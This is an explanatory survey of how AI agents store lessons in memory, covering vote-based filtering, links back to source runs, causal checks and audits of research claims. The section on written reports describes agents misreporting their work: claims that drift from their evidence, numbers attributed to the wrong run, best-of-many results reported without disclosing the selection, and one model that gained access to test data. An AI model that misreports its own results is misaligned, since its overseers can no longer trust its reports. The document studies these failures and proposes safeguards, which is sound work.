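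None of these studies traces a chance outcome through to new lessons that repeat the mistake. To test this, researchers could start many copies of an agent on the same tasks and give half of them a false lesson and the other half an irrelevant fact. After 100 tasks, they would delete both items and count how many new lessons contained the same false claim. Ye and colleagues put the cost of one pass through WebArena's 812 tasks at about $25 with GPT-5-mini, so 20 passes for each group would cost about $1,000.

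## Ways to record lessons with their evidence

A memory system can stop a false lesson from spreading by rejecting it before storage, or by storing enough evidence for a later agent to see how weak it is. Better instructions for writing lessons help, as Nakayashiki found, but the model that wrote the lesson still decides what to store. Several newer designs add a separate check, and in most of them another model gives a second opinion on the same record. Few designs require a causal check, which needs a new run with the supposed cause changed.

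### Several attempts and two votes

In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied lessons that endorse an agent's mistake. For example, suppose an airline doesn't let customers pay for reservation changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to pay with one, fails, blames the order of its steps, and stores advice to reorder them and retry. They call this a Self-Confirmation Trap.

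EDV (Execute-Distill-Verify) uses three models for each task. Two attempt the task twice each. The third compares the four trajectories and proposes one to three lessons. The first two then vote separately on each lesson, which enters memory only if both approve. They are instructed to reject by default and to demand evidence from the trajectories.

On customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, human annotators labelled 5.0% of EDV's stored lessons as traps, compared with 11.0% for a version of ReasoningBank that compares four attempts by one model and 22.0% for an agent that reflected on a single attempt. The annotators didn't know which method had produced each lesson. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons the annotators labelled, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

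They also applied different approval rules to one pool of proposed lessons, 80% of which were correct. The table converts their percentages into lessons kept out of every 100 proposed.

| Rule | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80 | 20 |
| First reviewer approves | 72 | 8 |
| Second reviewer approves | 70 | 6 |
| Both approve | 66 | 2 |

Requiring both votes removes about 18 wrong lessons and 14 correct ones. That is about six more of each than the first reviewer removes alone, so adding the second vote is worthwhile only if a wrong lesson does more harm than a correct one does good.

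A further experiment measured that harm directly. The team chose new shop tasks for which the memory returned a known trap and ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions. The agent succeeded in 40% of runs with the false lesson, 55% with the lesson removed, and 65% with it corrected. This is causal evidence that false lessons can hurt performance, but it covers only tasks selected because the memory returned a trap.

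The two reviewers seem to have made different mistakes. The first approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the second 32%. If their errors were independent, both would have approved about 13% of them, close to the actual 12%. But the reviewers and the human annotators all judged lessons against the same trajectories and shop rules. This lets them catch lessons that recommend something the rules forbid. But a lesson that credits a lucky score to a longer warm-up contradicts nothing in the record, so both reviewers could approve it and an annotator could mark it correct. EDV never reruns a task to test a lesson.

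The vote's effect on task performance is unclear because the measured differences could be noise. The success rate on shop tasks was 88.6% with the vote and 87.1% without it. In the ReasoningBank version, the rate was only 0.4 points higher with the same vote. The vote added about 6% to the text the models processed while building the memory.

### Links back to the original run

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, which stores every lesson without a vote but links each one to its source. After a run, a model writes a diagnosis of why the run succeeded or failed, and up to three lessons. Each lesson includes when it applies, which run it came from and whether that run succeeded. An agent with a new task receives all the lessons and can open the diagnosis or the full trajectory behind any of them. Its prompt includes an instruction to do this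 when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another, or comes from a failed run.

In one crafting game, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. An agent whose lessons linked to the runs they came from opened the successful run, saw the procedure work, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links followed the wrong lesson and failed.

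Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone, and 90.2 with the links. Lee and colleagues also measured how often agents failed tasks that they normally solved without memory. The rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. It was 9.7% when the team reran the agent without memory, so many of the failures that seem to be caused by a lesson would have happened anyway. The links made each task about 17% more expensive.

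Some of the benefit probably came from the prompt, because only the agent with links was told to question the lessons. Even in runs where it opened no sources, it scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the agent without links, depending on the group of tasks, and reported using fewer lessons. Giving both agents the same instructions would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the links.

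A reader who follows a link can catch a lesson that misreports its own run. With the warm-up lesson, the reader would also see that each setting was run only once. But the link can't show what a second run would have scored, and the team acknowledges that a link "does not verify the insight".

### Cautious instructions and recorded predictions

*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that practises in unfamiliar software before attempting the real tasks. One model does the exercises and writes the memory, a second checks the results, and a third chooses what to practise next. The first model has the instruction "Make causal claims only when your trajectory and evidence support them". A later prompt instructs it to search the whole memory for unsupported explanations and qualify or remove them. No other model approves the wording, so the first model still judges its own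 evidence.

The instructions for choosing exercises may be more useful. After a success, the third model should set more practice only if it would test an uncertain or overgeneralised conclusion. After a failure, it should prefer an exercise that separates competing explanations. The system can therefore produce a causal test, but a lesson can enter memory without one.

The average score on 82 desktop tasks was 72.0 without practice and 79.0 with it. This comparison tests the practice and the memory together, not the instruction about causal claims, and it may exaggerate the gain. Only 41 of the tasks had new scores, and the rest kept their old ones. In one documented batch, the team selected tasks that had not received full marks. Regression to the mean would raise the average even if the practice taught the agent nothing.

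In *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), before an agent tests an edit to a harness, it must write down which tasks should improve, which successful tasks the edit might damage, and how to confirm that the edit took effect. It then runs the new harness and accepts the edit only if the expected improvements appear, the at-risk tasks still succeed, and the edit is confirmed to have taken effect. If the records don't show the cause of a failure, the agent can mark it as unresolved and collect more data. According to the paper, two other systems, Agentic Harness Engineering and HarnessX, also record the expected effects of changes and check them afterwards.

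In one example, the advice an agent needed was already in memory, but the harness had switched it off for that situation. Switching it on fixed the target task but made related tasks fail, so the agent rejected the edit, which would have passed a check on the target task alone.

This is a causal check of the edit, because it compares new runs with and without it. It tests the explanation less thoroughly, since an edit can help for a reason other than the one the agent diagnosed. The same agent also sets the conditions and judges whether they hold, with no person reviewing either step. When Wang and colleagues added their diagnosis and validation steps to another system that improves harnesses, its average score on simulated science tasks rose by 21.6 points. The experiment doesn't show how much of this large gain came from writing down predictions.

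### Checking written reports

Research agents also write papers, where a false explanation can reach people who never see the runs. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "claim drift" for cases where an agent still presents a claim as supported even though it doesn't match the source, code or experiment behind it. For example, an agent may plan an addition to a model, build a replacement for the model instead, and then report the score as evidence for the addition. Claim drift also includes crediting a whole system's gain to a component that nobody tested separately.

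XCIENTIST keeps records that connect each claim to its evidence. Its developers audited claims from XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research tasks. The published rate combines confirmed mismatches with claims that the auditors couldn't verify. It was 3.6% to 16.7% for XCIENTIST and 10.0% to 100% for the others, depending on the task and the type of claim. A claim can appear more than once in the published counts if it needed several kinds of support.

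| System | Claims checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 8% |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 51% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 64% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 48% |

Most of the difference is in record-keeping. EvoScientist had about the same share of confirmed mismatches as XCIENTIST, though auditors can't find a mismatch where there are no records. Among the claims they could settle, mismatches made up about 1% for XCIENTIST, 2% for EvoScientist, 13% for InternAgent-1.5 and 10% for AI-Scientist-v2. The last three figures are based on only 14 mismatches in total, and the audit came from XCIENTIST's developers.

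The audit checks whether the evidence for a claim exists and matches the claim. It doesn't run missing experiments, but it can stop a claim from going beyond what the completed experiments support. In one task, XCIENTIST designed a memory system that raised a measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391 while using 64% less text per question. Some components had no ablation, so Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the whole system and leave open how much each part contributed.

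In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) save every step of a research project and let separate audit agents inspect the code and logs, reproduce results and run follow-up analyses. When the team inserted false claims into the records, an audit agent found them with an F1 score of 96.5%. People who worked with audit agents reported findings that matched inserted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and the code. The agents also gave the first group access to the full research record, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agents' own analysis added.

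The inserted errors are also easier to catch than a false mechanism, because each one conflicts with an otherwise sound record. In a real case, audit agents found that a model under development had gained access to the test data. The team traced this to a particular round, restored an earlier version, blocked the access and reran the affected work. An audit agent can test a causal claim by running a follow-up that changes the supposed cause, whereas tracing the claim through the files only gives a second opinion.

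An AI agent can attach a real number to the wrong claim. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI agents. About four-fifths of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

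The team wrote a program that also checks whether the words around a number refer to the right result. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and the annotators could trace most of the rest (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so a claim the program doesn't verify shouldn't be counted as false. A language model given the same evidence recovered more of the sound claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

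A record also needs the number of attempts, because a number can come from the right run and still mislead. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and reported the best for each dataset, often without mentioning the selection. Each reported score could pass a check of its source, but little of the claimed improvement remained after a correction for the selection.

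### Experiments designed to break a claim

A complete record can still describe a poor experiment. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent that changes a method, a dataset and a setting at once has observed a difference but hasn't tested its explanation. They add that agents now routinely calculate statistical significance, but deciding whether a test suits the question is still not automated.

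Fa and Culjak (2026) propose in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should mainly look for ways their claims could fail. Each result would come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would suggest other explanations and run checks that the conclusion should fail if, for instance, a hidden third factor had produced the result. Reviewers would use their own agents to attack the main claim. Readers should treat a claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

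Part of their argument is that researchers always knew they should try to refute their own results, but each extra check took time they could have spent on publishing. If an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can produce attempts to refute it just as easily, so there is less excuse for leaving them out.

In a demonstration of this danger, two agents analysed the same US health survey. One was told to find a link between higher vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find none. Both had to make defensible choices, and both succeeded. The first found that symptoms were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The second reported its result per single unit, which converts to 0.005 points higher for every 10 units (interval 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher).

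The two results don't contradict each other, because the second interval includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was less precise and could not rule out the effect that the first one found. The example still supports the warning, because a reader who saw only the conclusions would think the results were opposite.

Fa and Culjak don't test their standard, but they point to POPPER, a 2025 system that designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis while limiting the false positive rate. POPPER only analyses existing data. The argument about cost is also weaker for new experiments, since a training run costs the same whether it is meant to support a claim or refute it. But an agent that tunes a model can run the experiment itself, which an agent with a fixed health survey can't.

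An agent that chooses its own tests may choose easy ones. If a true explanation passes a test 90% of the time and a false one passes 30% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the false one passes 80% of the time, the ratio is about 1.1, so a pass provides hardly any evidence. A proposed test should therefore come with a rival explanation that would probably fail it.

### One lesson from start to finish

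In this invented example, an agent lowers a classifier's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0005, and the score rises from 71.0 to 72.4. Scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The agent writes, "Lowering the learning rate worked because it stabilised training."

The agent tried 40 changes and retested the best five, including this one. In ten new runs of each setting, the average rose from 71.1 to 71.9, a gain of 0.8 points with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.4. These averages exclude the inflated first score of 72.4. The gain is still significant after a correction for five comparisons (p is about 0.008, and the limit is 0.01). The new rate appears in the training logs, and the gain on held-out images is 0.7 points.

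The logs also show fewer jumps in the loss. That is weak evidence for the explanation, because a lower learning rate would usually reduce the jumps whether or not they had been hurting accuracy. The gain might instead come from smaller updates near the end of training, when the model needs only fine adjustments. The record should separate what the agent measured from what it supposes.

| Field | Entry |
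|---|---|
| Change | Learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 |
| Observed effect | +0.8 points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.4) |
| Runs | 10 new runs per setting, with links to the logs |
| Attempts made | 40 changes tried, best 5 retested |
| Tests passed | Logged rate correct; significant after correction; +0.7 on held-out images |
| Cause | Untested. Hypothesis written after the first score: fewer jumps in the loss |
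| Range | This classifier and dataset, 10,000 training steps |
| Delete if | 10 further runs per setting give an average gain below 0.2 points |

If the change adds 0.8 points, the deletion rule will wrongly delete the lesson about 1% of the time. If the change adds nothing, the rule will delete the lesson only about 77% of the time, so a useless lesson may need a second check.

The agent can test the explanation with ten more runs at the old learning rate, using gradient clipping to stop the jumps. If the jumps stop and accuracy doesn't improve, the system should delete the explanation but keep the advice, since the measured gain doesn't depend on the explanation being right. Storing the explanation in a separate field makes this possible.

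The links to the runs would also show if several later lessons that seem to agree all go back to these same 20 runs.

### Costs and one-off lessons

The search in this example took 40 runs. Retesting five finalists and the old setting ten times each takes another 60, so the whole process needs two and a half times as many runs. Retesting also produces fewer lessons. A change that really adds 0.8 points would fail the corrected test nearly half the time, so the agent should record a change that fails as unconfirmed, not as useless.

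Reruns matter when a lesson explains a score that varies between runs, but a fixed minimum number of runs would also discard lessons that need only one. In an example from the EDV paper, an agent asked a translation tool for "English" and got an error message saying that the tool required a standard language code. The lesson to use "en" needs no further trials, because the rule is in the message and a later agent can check it with one call. Some lesson-writing prompts require two successful trajectories, which could exclude this lesson.

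Some useful events can't be repeated, such as a server failure during an annual update. A system can store one as a dated observation with a link to the log and make no claim about how often it will happen. Long records take up space in an agent's prompt, but only the advice, its range and the status of the explanation need to be there. As in WikiTrace, the agent can open the rest when it needs to.

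An untested explanation can be worth keeping because it can help predict where a lesson will fail. If the lower learning rate helps by reducing jumps, it should do little for a model whose loss is already smooth. An agent working on such a model then has a reason to test the advice before following it, which it wouldn't have from the 0.8-point figure alone. The explanation also suggests the clipping experiment, which can be useful even if the explanation is wrong.

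A model that summarises the memory could easily drop the label and turn "untested hypothesis: fewer jumps" back into "because it stabilised training". The program should therefore store the label in its own field, copy it unchanged into every summary, and change it only in response to a new test result.
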